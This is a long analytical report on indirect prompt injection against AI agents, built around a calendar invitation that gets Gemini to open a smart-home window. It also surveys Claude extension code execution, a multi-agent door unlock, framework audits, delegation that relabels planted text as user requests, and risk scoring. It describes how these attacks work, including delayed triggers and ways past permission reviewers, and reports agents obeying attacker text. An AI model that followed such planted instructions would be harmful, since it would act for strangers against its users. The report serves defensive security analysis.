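- Source authorization: the instructions the agent follows come from authenticated sources, such as the logged-in user.
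- Data isolation: information goes only where its source has permission to send it.

They reserve "confused deputy" for cases in which an authenticated user lacks a permission that the agent has. In their example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent that is allowed to for everyone's salaries, and the agent lists them. The calendar case falls outside this definition because the owner of a window has the right to open it. It does fit the older, looser sense of the term, since the sender has no right to the window. Ji and colleagues use the term in a third way, for instructions that one agent passes to another to get something done.

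Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a violation of both source authorization and action alignment, and the calendar case meets that definition. Action alignment fails because opening a window doesn't help the user learn what is on next week. Source authorization fails because the instruction came from an unauthenticated sender. The user's "thanks" also contributed to the tool call, but one unauthenticated source of instructions is enough to violate source authorization.

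Task alignment is less useful here because the framework assesses the agent's work up to the point just before the action. By then the assistant has only fetched and reported some events, which is what the user wanted. A defence that monitored only the general direction of the work might raise the alarm after the window had opened.

Data isolation also fails if one traces the command's arguments to the sender's text, because they then reached the home without permission, but the flow looks legitimate if one treats them as the orchestrator's own output. The attack that sent event titles to an outside server is a clearer failure of data isolation, because it gave the user's private information to someone who had no right to it.

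A defender who adopts this framework has to label the source of each calendar event, or even each field within it. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant, where the user's pantry database is an authenticated source and recipe blogs are unauthenticated ones. A calendar resembles the pantry because it is the user's own database and the user's own account retrieves it. But if the defender labelled the whole calendar as authenticated, the stranger's event title would also be accepted as a legitimate source of instructions.

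The formula Siu and colleagues use to combine the properties also makes their test for sources redundant. They accept an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's task, because people do ask agents to follow recipes from websites. But the formula already requires every action to serve the task, so the test for sources excludes no additional actions.

This matters when an attacker alters a request instead of inventing one. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe page that tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use, and they call this a violation even though the purchase serves the task. In the combined formula, the clause on sources would allow it, and only data isolation might still catch it. A user might also ask for some fresh air, and a planted event title might specify the ground-floor window at the back. Opening that window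 serves the request, but it also gives a burglar a way in that the attacker chose.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They describe the four properties using ideal functions that no current system can fully compute, and they say that determining which input caused a model's action is an open problem. They also focus on one agent working for one user and don't specify how authority should pass between agents. Gemini's orchestrator hands tasks to a home agent, so their analysis applies most easily if one treats the whole assistant as a single agent.

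### Escalation as jailbreaking

Brodt and colleagues give "privilege escalation" a third meaning. They divide promptware attacks into seven stages, modelled on the "kill chain" that security analysts use to describe network intrusions. Prompt injection gets the attacker's text into the model's context. Privilege escalation comes next and means jailbreaking, or getting the model to do something it was trained or instructed by the developer to refuse, so the privilege gained is the model's compliance. A later stage, lateral movement, covers spreading from one agent, app or user to another.

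Nassi co-wrote this paper and was lead author of the 2025 calendar study, but the terminology changed between the two. This paper describes the step from the calendar to the home agent, which the calendar study called escalating privileges, as lateral movement between agents. The calendar study had used that term for launching Zoom.

In their survey of 36 incidents and studies, Brodt and colleagues find five of the seven stages in the calendar attack. They list delayed tool invocation, in which the injected instruction waits for the user to say "thanks", under privilege escalation. This classification is open to question. Gemini is supposed to open windows when users ask, so the attacker had no trained refusal to overcome, and Brodt and colleagues write that injection alone may be enough if the model would normally perform the requested action. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe delayed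 invocation as a way to evade defences during the injection stage. The classification does have some support, because the delay may have bypassed a restriction on acting in the same turn as outside text arrives, and that restriction is a kind of boundary.

Under this definition, the clearest privilege escalation in the 2025 study is probably the abusive speech, even though that attack involved no other service, because companies train models not to insult their users.

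The definition a defender uses affects where they spend money. A defender who read "privilege escalation" in this sense and invested in training the model to refuse harmful requests would do little to protect the window, because the request isn't harmful in itself. Defenses against lateral movement are more relevant, but Brodt and colleagues find that researchers have studied them much less. They list only three types: detecting prompts that copy themselves, limiting which tools the agent can use at each step, and isolating sensitive data behind an intermediary.

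### Does the name fit?

The table applies the three definitions to cases from the study and to two others.

| Case | Ji and colleagues | Siu and colleagues | Brodt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted title opens a window | Privilege escalation | Indirect prompt injection | Lateral movement between agents |
| A planted title starts a video call | Privilege escalation | Indirect prompt injection | Lateral movement between applications |
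| A planted title deletes an event | Privilege escalation | Indirect prompt injection | Injection, without lateral movement |
| The assistant opens a window by mistake | Escalation by the formula, but excluded by assumption | Capability misuse | Not an attack |
| An employee obtains salaries through an agent | Apparently not, since the request needs the action | Confused deputy | Not clearly covered |

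"Privilege escalation" is a reasonable name for the window case if the privileges are those of the sender or the calendar agent, since neither could open a window directly. It doesn't fit the user's privileges, because the user always had the right to open the window, and it would mislead engineers if it sent them looking for a failed permission check. "Cross-service escalation" at least makes clear that the attacker gained reach by moving from one service to another. It also excludes the deletion of an event, which a defender could stop by simpler means.

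### Which of the old remedies still work

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), they expanded a list of five that Saltzer published in 1974, based on his experience with Multics, an early multi-user system. Several of the eight apply to assistants, but not always in their original form.

Least privilege means running a program with only the privileges it needs for its job. This is fairly easy for a compiler, whose job stays the same. A general assistant's job is whatever the user asks next, and over a year that may include the calendar, the windows, the boiler and the camera. If engineers set its privileges once to cover everything it might have to do, they rule out almost nothing.

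The principle becomes useful again if the limit applies to each request. A user who says "thanks" needs no tools, so the home agent should be unavailable for that request. This is essentially Ji and colleagues' minimal set, and it has the same difficulty, since something has to determine which tools a request needs. If the orchestrator does this while a stranger's text is in its context, the text can influence the decision. Brodt and colleagues expect tool limits at each step to reduce the damage without preventing the initial compromise, and they rate the engineering effort as high.

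Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, according to the summary of the 1975 paper in *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*. An assistant needs this too, but it isn't enough. Nothing in the calendar study suggests that a call bypassed a check. A check on whether the user was allowed to open the window would have correctly passed. To stop the attack, the system would also have to check whether the user had asked for the window to open, or whose text had led to the command.

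Hardy's remedies are hard to apply to the orchestrator for a related reason. Switching hats resembles the rule of thumb, passed on by David C, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. Tymshare's programmers could find the line of code that wrote the debugging output and switch authority there, but the orchestrator has no line that handles only the stranger's words, because the model produces each output from the whole context. An engineer can lower privileges for the entire session once outside text has arrived, but not for the invitation alone.

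Capabilities, tokens that grant specific permissions, would help if users supplied them with each request. A calendar invitation couldn't supply the one needed to operate a window, and a user's "thanks" wouldn't include it. But users connect their home once and expect the assistant to manage it from then on, so the assistant holds standing permission for everything in it. To grant permissions per request instead, a trusted component would have to translate the user's ordinary language into specific permissions before the assistant read anything from outside.

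The principle of fail-safe defaults also carries over with little change. It holds that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it, an idea that Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Gemini does the reverse by automatically gaining access to newly added home devices. A safer default would leave each new device disconnected until the user chose to connect it, though this wouldn't protect someone who had deliberately connected a motorised window.

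The other principle is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the protective part of a system small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that ordinary use doesn't reveal unwanted ways in, because ordinary users don't look for them, so somebody has to inspect the mechanism, line by line if necessary. Nobody can inspect a large language model this way, which is a good reason not to rely on the model to decide whether a stranger's text may open a window. A short piece of ordinary code between the orchestrator and the home agent could be simple enough to inspect, provided it received reliable information about what the user asked for and where the rest of the text came from.

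## Which other assistants and frameworks allow it?

Many agents besides Gemini read text from outsiders and can also act for the user. Researchers have tested several of them, along with some of the frameworks developers use to build agents, and the weakness seems to be common. But outside Gemini, nearly all the harm they have demonstrated is digital. The closest published case to the open window involves a door lock, which may have been simulated.

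### The search agent and the smart lock

Ji and colleagues built this case to test their definition of privilege escalation on a system with several agents. They used AIOS-AutoGen, which combines two pieces of software. AIOS runs agents much as an operating system runs apps, and AutoGen lets agents work together by sending each other messages. In the scenario, the user has installed a web-browsing application from a third-party repository. The application includes a search agent with a tool for Google searches. The system also has a trusted agent that manages the house's locks and has a tool called UnlockDoor.

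The search agent is malicious. Its developer has given it standing instructions, hidden from the user, to request that the front door be open before it searches for anything. When the user runs a search, AutoGen in this setup broadcasts the agent's request to every other agent, and the lock agent calls UnlockDoor.

The search agent had no access to the lock, but it could message the lock agent, which would unlock the door at another agent's request. In Gemini, only the orchestrator can start another agent, so this direct route isn't possible.

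A malicious agent is also a different threat from a calendar invitation because the user has to install it. Ji and colleagues therefore describe a second version in which the search agent is not malicious and the attacker plants instructions in content the agent retrieves. The search agent passes the request on, and the lock agent again unlocks the door. This is the same kind of cross-service escalation as the window case, with a web search in place of the calendar.

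The researchers repeated the attacks on the standard version of AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT. Agents in AIOS-MetaGPT send messages to each other individually, so the weakness doesn't depend on broadcasting. The researchers conclude that it is "pervasive" in leading multi-agent systems, which is a broad conclusion to draw from three frameworks, two of which run on AIOS.

Ji and colleagues describe a call to the UnlockDoor tool, but they don't describe a lock or give a success rate. Their other home tests, in which a guest tries to make an agent open the front door, also end in tool calls. This matters less for whether an agent would issue the command than for whether a burglar would get in, because a real lock might demand a PIN.

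### Alexa+, Siri and Home Assistant

There seem to be no published tests in which planted text makes Alexa+, Siri or Home Assistant operate a device. Alexa+ is the version of Amazon's Alexa that uses large language models, Siri is Apple's assistant, and Home Assistant is an open-source home-automation system that users can connect to a language model. All three can control home devices, so they are obvious ones to test.

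The lack of results doesn't show whether these systems are vulnerable. Even Gemini's exposure differed between Android and the iPhone. Another company's exposure would depend on whether its product reads messages or events from strangers, whether the model that reads them also chooses the device commands, and how long the text stays in the model's context. Home Assistant should be the easiest of the three to examine because its code is public, but its users can choose different models and devices, so results from one installation might not apply to another.

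### Calendar attacks that ended in digital harm

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed another attack on Gemini that begins with a calendar invitation. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) describes the steps. The attacker puts instructions in the event's description, which take effect when the user asks Gemini about their schedule, for example whether Saturday is free. Gemini then looks through the user's events, including the attacker's. In Miggo's test, it summarised the user's meetings for one day, created a new event and pasted the summary into its description. It told the user only that the time slot was free. The attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

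The attack requires the user to ask Gemini about the calendar, so it is a stretch for Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, to claim in a report quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that it worked "without any direct user interaction". But the user does less than in the 2025 demonstrations, where the planted text usually waited for a second message such as "thanks". Gemini seems to have read the calendar and written to it in response to one question, which suggests that an attacker doesn't always need to wait for a second message, at least when both actions take place in the calendar.

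The planted text, the private meetings and the new event in Miggo's attack were all in the same service, so the attack isn't cross-service escalation. An assistant with access only to a calendar could leak the calendar this way. It is less clear how the attacker could see the new event. Google says that Gemini can't invite guests to events, so the attacker presumably relied on how the victim shared the calendar. If so, a colleague would be better placed to use the attack than a stranger.

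The later attack through phone notifications could use messages from WhatsApp or Slack, according to *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Google had changed Gemini after the 2025 demonstrations, but Eliyahu told Android Authority that his company's attack still got past active security warnings. Google has since added protections against it.

LayerX's February 2026 report, *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, is a closer match for the window case because the text came from a calendar and the harm occurred outside it. The report concerns extensions, each an MCP server, that give the desktop application of Anthropic's assistant Claude access to other software and to the computer itself. Unlike Chrome extensions, which run in a sandbox that limits what they can reach, these run unsandboxed with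 full privileges, and some can execute commands on the computer.

LayerX, a browser-security company, created a calendar event with an innocuous title and a description with instructions to download and run some code. A user then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude read the event through its calendar connection and passed the instructions to an extension that could execute commands, and the extension ran the code.

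Anthropic declined to change the product. It told the researchers that the problem fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is designed to resist, because users choose which local extensions to install and what to let them do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the attack requires the victim to have intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. This undercuts the claim that the attack is "zero-click" and needs no consent. But someone who lets a tool run commands without asking probably expects those commands to serve their own requests, and may not have considered that a stranger could supply them through the calendar.

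The user's request also makes the Claude case weaker evidence than the window case that a model will obey text it was only supposed to report. "Take care of it" can be read as asking Claude to act on whatever the events contain, and a human assistant given the same instruction might reasonably carry out a task from the calendar. In the window case, the user had asked only to hear about upcoming meetings. The Claude case does show how much authority a vague request can give to the person who wrote the event.

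According to Infosecurity Magazine, LayerX researcher Roy Paz himself gave the attack its score of 10, the maximum on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of security flaws. The report's figure of more than 10,000 active users doesn't measure how many had both connected a calendar and let a command-running extension act without asking, as the attack requires. The harm in the demonstration was digital, although code with full privileges could presumably also switch on the computer's camera.

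### What a framework checks before it runs a tool

These cases all involve finished products, but developers who build their own agents often start from a framework, which supplies the code that connects a model to its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of two widely used framework families, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company. The audit examined what the software does by default after a compromised model asks for a tool call.

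The audit depends on the distinction between capability gating and per-call authorization. Capability gating decides in advance which tools an agent may call. Per-call authorization decides, when the agent makes a call, whether that call may run with those arguments. For example, capability gating can let a shop's support agent issue refunds, while per-call authorization would decide whether it may refund a particular amount to a particular account.

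The path from the model's output to the action, known as the dispatch path, is short:

1. The model outputs the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
2. The framework looks up the name among the tools that the developer has supplied.
3. In many cases, it checks that the arguments have the right form, for example that an amount is a number.
4. It runs the tool with those arguments.

The default path never checks whether the particular values are allowed. An attacker's account number has the same form as a supplier's, so it passes the third step. The table lists the audit's findings for each system.

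| System | What limits the agent by default | What the default lacks |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The list of tools, and usually the form of the arguments | A mandatory check on argument values. Developers can add a step for human approval |
| LlamaIndex | The list of tools | A central check on argument values. A tool's author can write in a request for human approval |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A fixed list of allowed actions and the permissions of the access key | A check on the amount, customer or destination of each payment |

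Mellafe Zuvic tied these findings to specific commits (saved versions of the code) so that others can inspect the same lines. Later versions may behave differently. He looked only at public code, and Stripe's own servers might apply further checks.

LangChain offers callbacks, code that runs when a tool is called, but one researcher finds that they let a developer observe a call without guaranteeing a way to stop it. In LlamaIndex, a request for a tool that doesn't exist produces an error message for the model but no security alert, so an attacker's failed attempts might go unnoticed.

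To confirm the gap in running software, he fed LangChain a model output, written in advance, that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change on a mock payment system, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the output was prewritten, these tests show what happens once a model has been fooled, but not how easy it is to fool one.

Mellafe Zuvic presents the findings as weak defaults that leave authorization to the developer, rather than as bugs in the frameworks. That is fair, because a general framework can't know which accounts a business is supposed to pay. But a developer who sees the framework check a call's form may wrongly assume that it has also checked whether the call is permitted.

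The audit didn't include home devices, but the same path would run a call to a window tool if a developer had supplied one. The missing check would be harder to write for windows. ScopeGate, the control that the audit proposes, relies on lists such as the accounts a business pays. A homeowner can't make a similar list of safe windows, because whether it is safe to open the living-room window depends on whether the homeowner or a burglar wants it open.

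### How often models attempt a forbidden call

The missing check would matter little if models almost never attempted unauthorised calls, so Mellafe Zuvic reports results for 27 models from his own companion study. Each model ran in a sandbox and read text that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. A trial counted as a successful attack if the model attempted the action or produced a secret marker that served as equivalent evidence.

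The 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might use for large volumes of routine work, attempted the forbidden call at a mean rate of 0.603, about three times the mean of 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024, and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the call in every trial, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Both groups contained models with unusually high rates, so price does not reliably predict how a particular model will behave.

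The wording of the planted text also made a large difference. In separate tests, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude instruction with one that made the same action look necessary for the task. GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action 28% of the time after the crude instruction and 100% of the time after the other. The rate rose from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large and from 0% to 57% for Gemma 3 12B. A company that tested its assistant only with crude instructions could badly underestimate the risk.

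The only reversal was in Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, which became more likely to make the attempt in English but less likely in Spanish, where its rate fell from 24% to 4%. The drop may reflect real resistance in Spanish, or it may come from the unusual way the test had to read the model's tool calls.

These numbers are useful but preliminary. They come from one independent author, who used his own set of attacks, delivered them in only one way and tested only single-turn conversations. He gives no confidence intervals for the two means. The numbers also measure attempts inside a sandbox, so a rate of 0.603 doesn't mean that 60% of attacks on real products would succeed. A product might block the call, ask the user about it or lack the tool.

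Even so, the gap between the groups could matter for home assistants. A company that answers millions of simple calendar questions has an obvious reason to use a cheap model, and the user may not know which model reads the invitations.

### How delegation can turn a stranger's text into a request

The software around a model labels each piece of text by its role. System messages carry the developer's instructions, user messages carry the user's requests, and tool results carry what a tool returns, such as the contents of a file. Training teaches the model to follow the first two and to treat instructions in tool results with caution, which helps only if the labels are correct.

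*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which write and run software for a user, and found that delegation can cause messages to be labelled with the wrong author. The harness is the program that assembles the model's context and carries out its tool calls. When the main agent delegates a task to a subagent, the harness creates a new context and inserts the task as a user message, although the main agent wrote it. If the main agent took the task from a file written by a stranger, the stranger's words are now labelled as the user's, and the subagent has no record of where they came from.

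The researchers first tried this on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. The attacker's files contained a request to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the computer. After reading the request directly, the main agent inspected the code, recognised the danger and refused. But the subagent started the server when the planted text led the main agent to delegate the job.

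They then switched on automatic permission review, in which a second model approves or blocks proposed actions. The reviewer still rated the action as high risk, but approved it because the delegated task appeared in the record as a user message, which the reviewer treated as the user's explicit agreement. Better detection of dangerous code wouldn't have prevented the approval, since the reviewer had already identified the risk.

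In the main experiment, a user asks a coding agent to set up and start a simple to-do application from files the attacker controls. He and colleagues chose 13 goals for the attacker, all digital, including stealing a credential, deleting a database and gaining remote access to the computer. They allowed up to ten attempts at each goal and compared delegation with three older attack methods that leave the planted text labelled as a tool result.

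With delegation, the attacker reached all 13 goals on all six coding agents. Three of the agents offer automatic review, and switching it on did not stop the attacker from reaching all 13. The table's third column gives the best result for any older method without review, and the last two columns give the success rate per attempt with delegation.

| Coding agent | Model | Goals reached by older methods | Delegation, no review | Delegation, with review |
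|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | Not available |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | Not available |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | Not available |

He and colleagues also report a mean success rate of 97.3%, but this counts only attempts in which the planted task had already reached a subagent as a user message. The rates per attempt are a better guide to overall risk because they include attempts in which the main agent never delegated the task. On Claude Code without review, the attack always worked once the task reached a subagent, but more than two-thirds of attempts failed before that point. Each rate is based on a few dozen attempts at most, so small differences, such as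 Claude Code's slightly higher rate with review, probably mean little.

The first half of the attack seems to rely on prompt injection, although the researchers say the attack doesn't. The main agent has to follow planted text that encourages it to delegate, which is indirect prompt injection in the usual sense. In the second half, which is new and doesn't seem to rely on injection, the harness itself gives the text a more trusted label.

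A stronger version of the attack places the text in a custom subagent's standing instructions, which rank above the user's messages. When those instructions stated the harmful behaviour openly, the attack worked in 55 of 117 combinations of goal and setup, none of them on Claude Code. When the behaviour was less visible, the attack worked in all 117, with a mean success rate of 80.3% per attempt.

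Delegation might also help explain why the lock agent carried out the search agent's request, and why Gemini's home agent carried out the orchestrator's. In both cases, the agent with the dangerous tool could not independently check whether the user wanted the action. This comparison is a guess, because neither study reports how the system labelled the request. In Gemini, relabelling could have been at most part of the problem, because the orchestrator had already decided to open the window before it passed on any command.

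The same relabelling can happen without a second agent. Some harnesses let an agent save a goal or schedule a task, and later insert the saved text into its context as a user message. He et al. tested four such routes across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and achieved all 13 of their goals on each. A home assistant that can schedule its own tasks might have a similar weakness. The text of a scheduled task could re-enter its context days later, without any reply from the user.

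## How likely and how harmful is it?

The tests on other assistants and frameworks show what planted text can make an agent do, but not how much a homeowner should worry. Nassi and colleagues tried to assess this for Gemini by giving each of their 14 scenarios a risk score, using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars.

### How the scoring works

Each scenario gets one score for impact and another for likelihood, and a grid combines them into a risk level from very low to critical.

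Nassi and colleagues rate each scenario for four kinds of harm, and the impact score is the worst of the four ratings. On the financial scale, a loss of less than $100 is minor and a loss of more than $10,000 is critical. The operational rating depends on how hard the effect is to undo. The safety scale includes distress as well as physical danger, but its top level covers only threats to life, such as someone hijacking a car while the user is driving it. On the privacy scale, leaking photos that are already on social media is minor, while leaking emails or recording the user live is critical.

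They score likelihood as the mean of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The last two columns give their values for the window case, first for Gemini as they found it and then with defences they recommend.

| Factor | Easiest case (3) | Hardest case (0) | Window, as found | Window, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools that only threat actors own | 3 | 1 |
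| Expertise | A layman | A group of data scientists | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Nothing, or public facts | How the assistant is built | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | Up to a year | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | None | Extensive | 2 | 2 |

For Gemini as they found it, the mean is

$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

A mean of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Opening a window has a critical impact, and a very likely attack with a critical impact is a critical risk on the grid.

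These values come from the paper's text, which differs slightly from its summary table. The text scores knowledge as 2 because the attacker must know the victim's email address, but at least one row of the table has a 3. With a 3, the window's mean score would be 2.67, which still counts as very likely.

The label "very likely" is misleading, though, because all six factors measure how easy the attack is to carry out. Nassi and colleagues also call the score "practicality". It doesn't include how many people want to open a stranger's window, or how often Gemini follows the planted text, which the study didn't measure. The score therefore doesn't show that a user will probably be attacked.

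Taking a mean also lets easy factors offset one that rules out most attackers. An attack that needed equipment only a few spyware makers own, but was otherwise as easy as possible, would score 0 on one factor and 3 on the other five. Its mean would be 2.5, the same as for an invitation sent from a laptop.

### Does the window deserve its critical rating?

The six values are the researchers' own judgements, and some are open to dispute. They score the window of opportunity as unlimited because an attacker can send an invitation at any time. But a burglar can't choose when the victim's motorised window opens, because that happens when the victim asks Gemini about meetings and then thanks it. The burglar would also need to know where the victim lives and whether the home has a motorised window, but the knowledge score covers only the victim's email address.

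These objections don't change the result much. A total of 15 is the lowest that counts as "very likely", so taking off one point lowers the attack to "likely" and the risk to "very high". The risk stays at high or above until the total drops below 8. Taking one point off each of the researchers' scores would still give a total of 9 and a high risk.

The impact score is also odd. The researchers rate the window attack as critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the user at home through the window. They rate the danger from burglars as severe, one level lower, and the financial harm as negligible, although a burglar might easily take more than $10,000 worth of property. They seem to have considered a break-in when rating the danger but not when rating the financial harm.

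The table compares the window with the other physical actions.

| | Window | Boiler | Lights | Zoom call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Negligible | Minor | Minor | Negligible |
| Operational | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Safety | Severe | Moderate | Moderate | Negligible |
| Privacy | Critical | Negligible | Negligible | Critical |
| Risk as found | Critical | High | High | Critical |
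| Risk with defences | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Risk with defences, if the attack is one point easier | High | Medium | Medium | High |

The method is good at separating the window from the lamp, but it can't rank actions within a level. The boiler and the lights have identical ratings on every scale, although a boiler running for a week in an empty house would presumably cost more than a lamp. The window and the video call share the top rating because of privacy. The window is also a greater danger to safety, but this doesn't affect its overall rating because only the worst scale counts.

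### Seventy-three per cent of what?

Nassi and colleagues' main finding is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. But their own list has four critical risks, two very high and four high, which makes 10 of 14, or 71%. The figures probably differ because their summary table has 15 rows, with the Zoom call listed once for the calendar version and once for the email version. Counting both gives 11 of 15, or 73%.

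The table seems to contain two other errors. It lists the file download as moderate for safety but minor overall, which breaks the rule that the overall rating is the worst individual one. Following the rule would make the download a high risk. Disinformation is rated minor in the text but negligible in the table, and using the text's rating would raise that risk from low to medium.

The percentage would mean little even if it were exact, because it depends on how the researchers divided up their scenarios. They counted the window, the boiler and the lights as three threats, although these are one attack with three different commands. Adding a motorised curtain would have raised the percentage again.

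### The score after defences

Nassi and colleagues then estimate how much risk would remain if an assistant had five defences, including checks on what goes into and comes out of each agent and a request for confirmation when outside data has played a part. They suppose that an attacker would now need advanced skills in AI, a cluster of GPUs (the processors used to train and run models), detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of work. The new mean is

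$$\frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

This counts as "unlikely", and the window becomes a medium risk.

That result is much more fragile than the original one. "Unlikely" ends at 1.2, so 7 is the highest total that qualifies. Adding one point to any factor except opportunity, which is already at its maximum, gives 1.33. The attack is then "moderately likely" and the window is a high risk again. Preparing the attack in three weeks instead of several months would be enough to raise the rating.

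The months and the GPUs are also assumptions, because the researchers didn't build the five defences and try to break them. If an attacker could instead use trial and error to find a wording that worked, on a laptop, in less than a month and with no inside knowledge, the scores would be 3, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 2. The mean would be 2.17 and the risk would be very high, so mitigation would have lowered the window's risk by only one level.

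Another reason for doubt is that every class of attack gets the same six scores, regardless of which defences apply to it. All five defences apply to the window attack, but only one, a limit on how many tools an agent may use in a row, applies to deleting a calendar event. It is hard to see why getting past one defence should take as much skill, hardware and time as getting past five.

The researchers' five defences differ from the ones Google says it deployed, so the estimate also doesn't measure the risk from today's Gemini. SafeBreach's later attack through phone notifications got past Google's defences until Google fixed that too. That success doesn't disprove the estimate, because professional researchers may well have the skills it assumes, but a score calculated in 2025 can't account for methods found later. Google's security team seems to agree. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s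 continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that the problem is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

### Has anyone done it for real?

As of late 2026, there seem to be no public reports of criminals using planted text to open a window, operate another home device or start a camera. The known physical cases are researchers' demonstrations.

Some counts of incidents include research as well as real-world attacks. The OECD's AI incident monitor classes the notification attack as an incident partly because researchers had exploited the flaw in demonstrations (*Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android*). Brodt and colleagues' survey of 36 cases also combines studies with real-world incidents, so the total doesn't show how often criminals use such attacks.

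Indirect prompt injection aimed at digital targets is much better documented. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. It confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. That is a fair description of the trend, but the traps are still rare.

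Most of these instructions aren't criminal either. About 81% came from website operators, and the most common template tells the model to return random numbers. Others try to identify bots, protect content or improve somebody's reputation. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on summarising such pages, the models complied in at most 8% of trials, and in about 1% or fewer when the page kept its structure instead of arriving as plain text. These rates are reassuring about crude text on web pages, but they are weaker evidence about an invitation written for one particular assistant.

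Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the reader's files. Nearly all of them were unsophisticated. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase may be from a very low base.

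Some attempts have had a clearer criminal purpose:

- Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.
- Planted text on a scam page tried to persuade an automated reviewer to approve the page's advertising. The case comes from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.
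- A file on a customer's computer tried to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Software from the company Forever Security stopped it, and nobody knows how the file got there. When the company's researchers tried the file themselves, mostly with a harmless substitute for the package, Codex obeyed in more than 90% of attempts.

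The Codex case is the most worrying of these because the text had reached a real user's machine and worked in tests. Its success rate is also much higher than the 8% that Khodayari and colleagues found, probably because the attacker wrote the file for one product and coding agents are built to follow that type of file.

Attackers also plant instructions in the tools themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes an Ox Security survey of 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among those Ox Security flagged as suspicious, 22% of MCP servers and 26% of agent skills, which are add-on instructions for agents, contained prompt injection or a related technique called tool poisoning. These percentages apply only to the flagged components, not to all MCP servers and skills.

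Legitimate companies have used the technique too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been trying to counter abuse by sending agents prompts that sought data from the user's computer, and that it has said it will stop.

### Calendar invitations for sale

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools sold on closed criminal forums that generate emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations containing planted instructions, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The calendar tool hides its instructions in what looks like a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the instructions tell the victim's assistant to upload financial data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. As in the Gemini demonstrations, the invitation appeared on the victim's calendar before the victim had accepted it, but the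 aim was to steal data and no device was involved.

An advertisement isn't evidence that a tool works. Proofpoint, which sells protection against such attacks, acknowledges that most reporting so far comes from researchers. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while tricking people directly is still profitable.

A market for attack tools would undermine Nassi and colleagues' estimate of the risk that remains after defences, because it assumes that the attacker does all the work alone. If a seller spent months finding a way past an assistant's defences and then rented it out, each buyer would need only a laptop, a subscription and the victim's email address.

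Physical attacks may also stay rare because an open window is useful only to someone nearby, whereas criminals can use stolen data from anywhere. The most likely attackers are people with an interest in a particular victim, such as a stalker or a former partner. They would send a single private invitation, which no scan of the public web could find, and the victim might assume that someone had forgotten to close the window.

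## Do confirmation prompts and injection detectors stop it?

Without changing the assistant's basic design, the company that runs it can try to detect a stranger's instructions before the model follows them, or ask the user to confirm before the assistant opens the window. Google did both after the 2025 disclosure. Less than two weeks after the calendar attacks became public, one of the researchers reported a way to open the window again.

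### What Google changed

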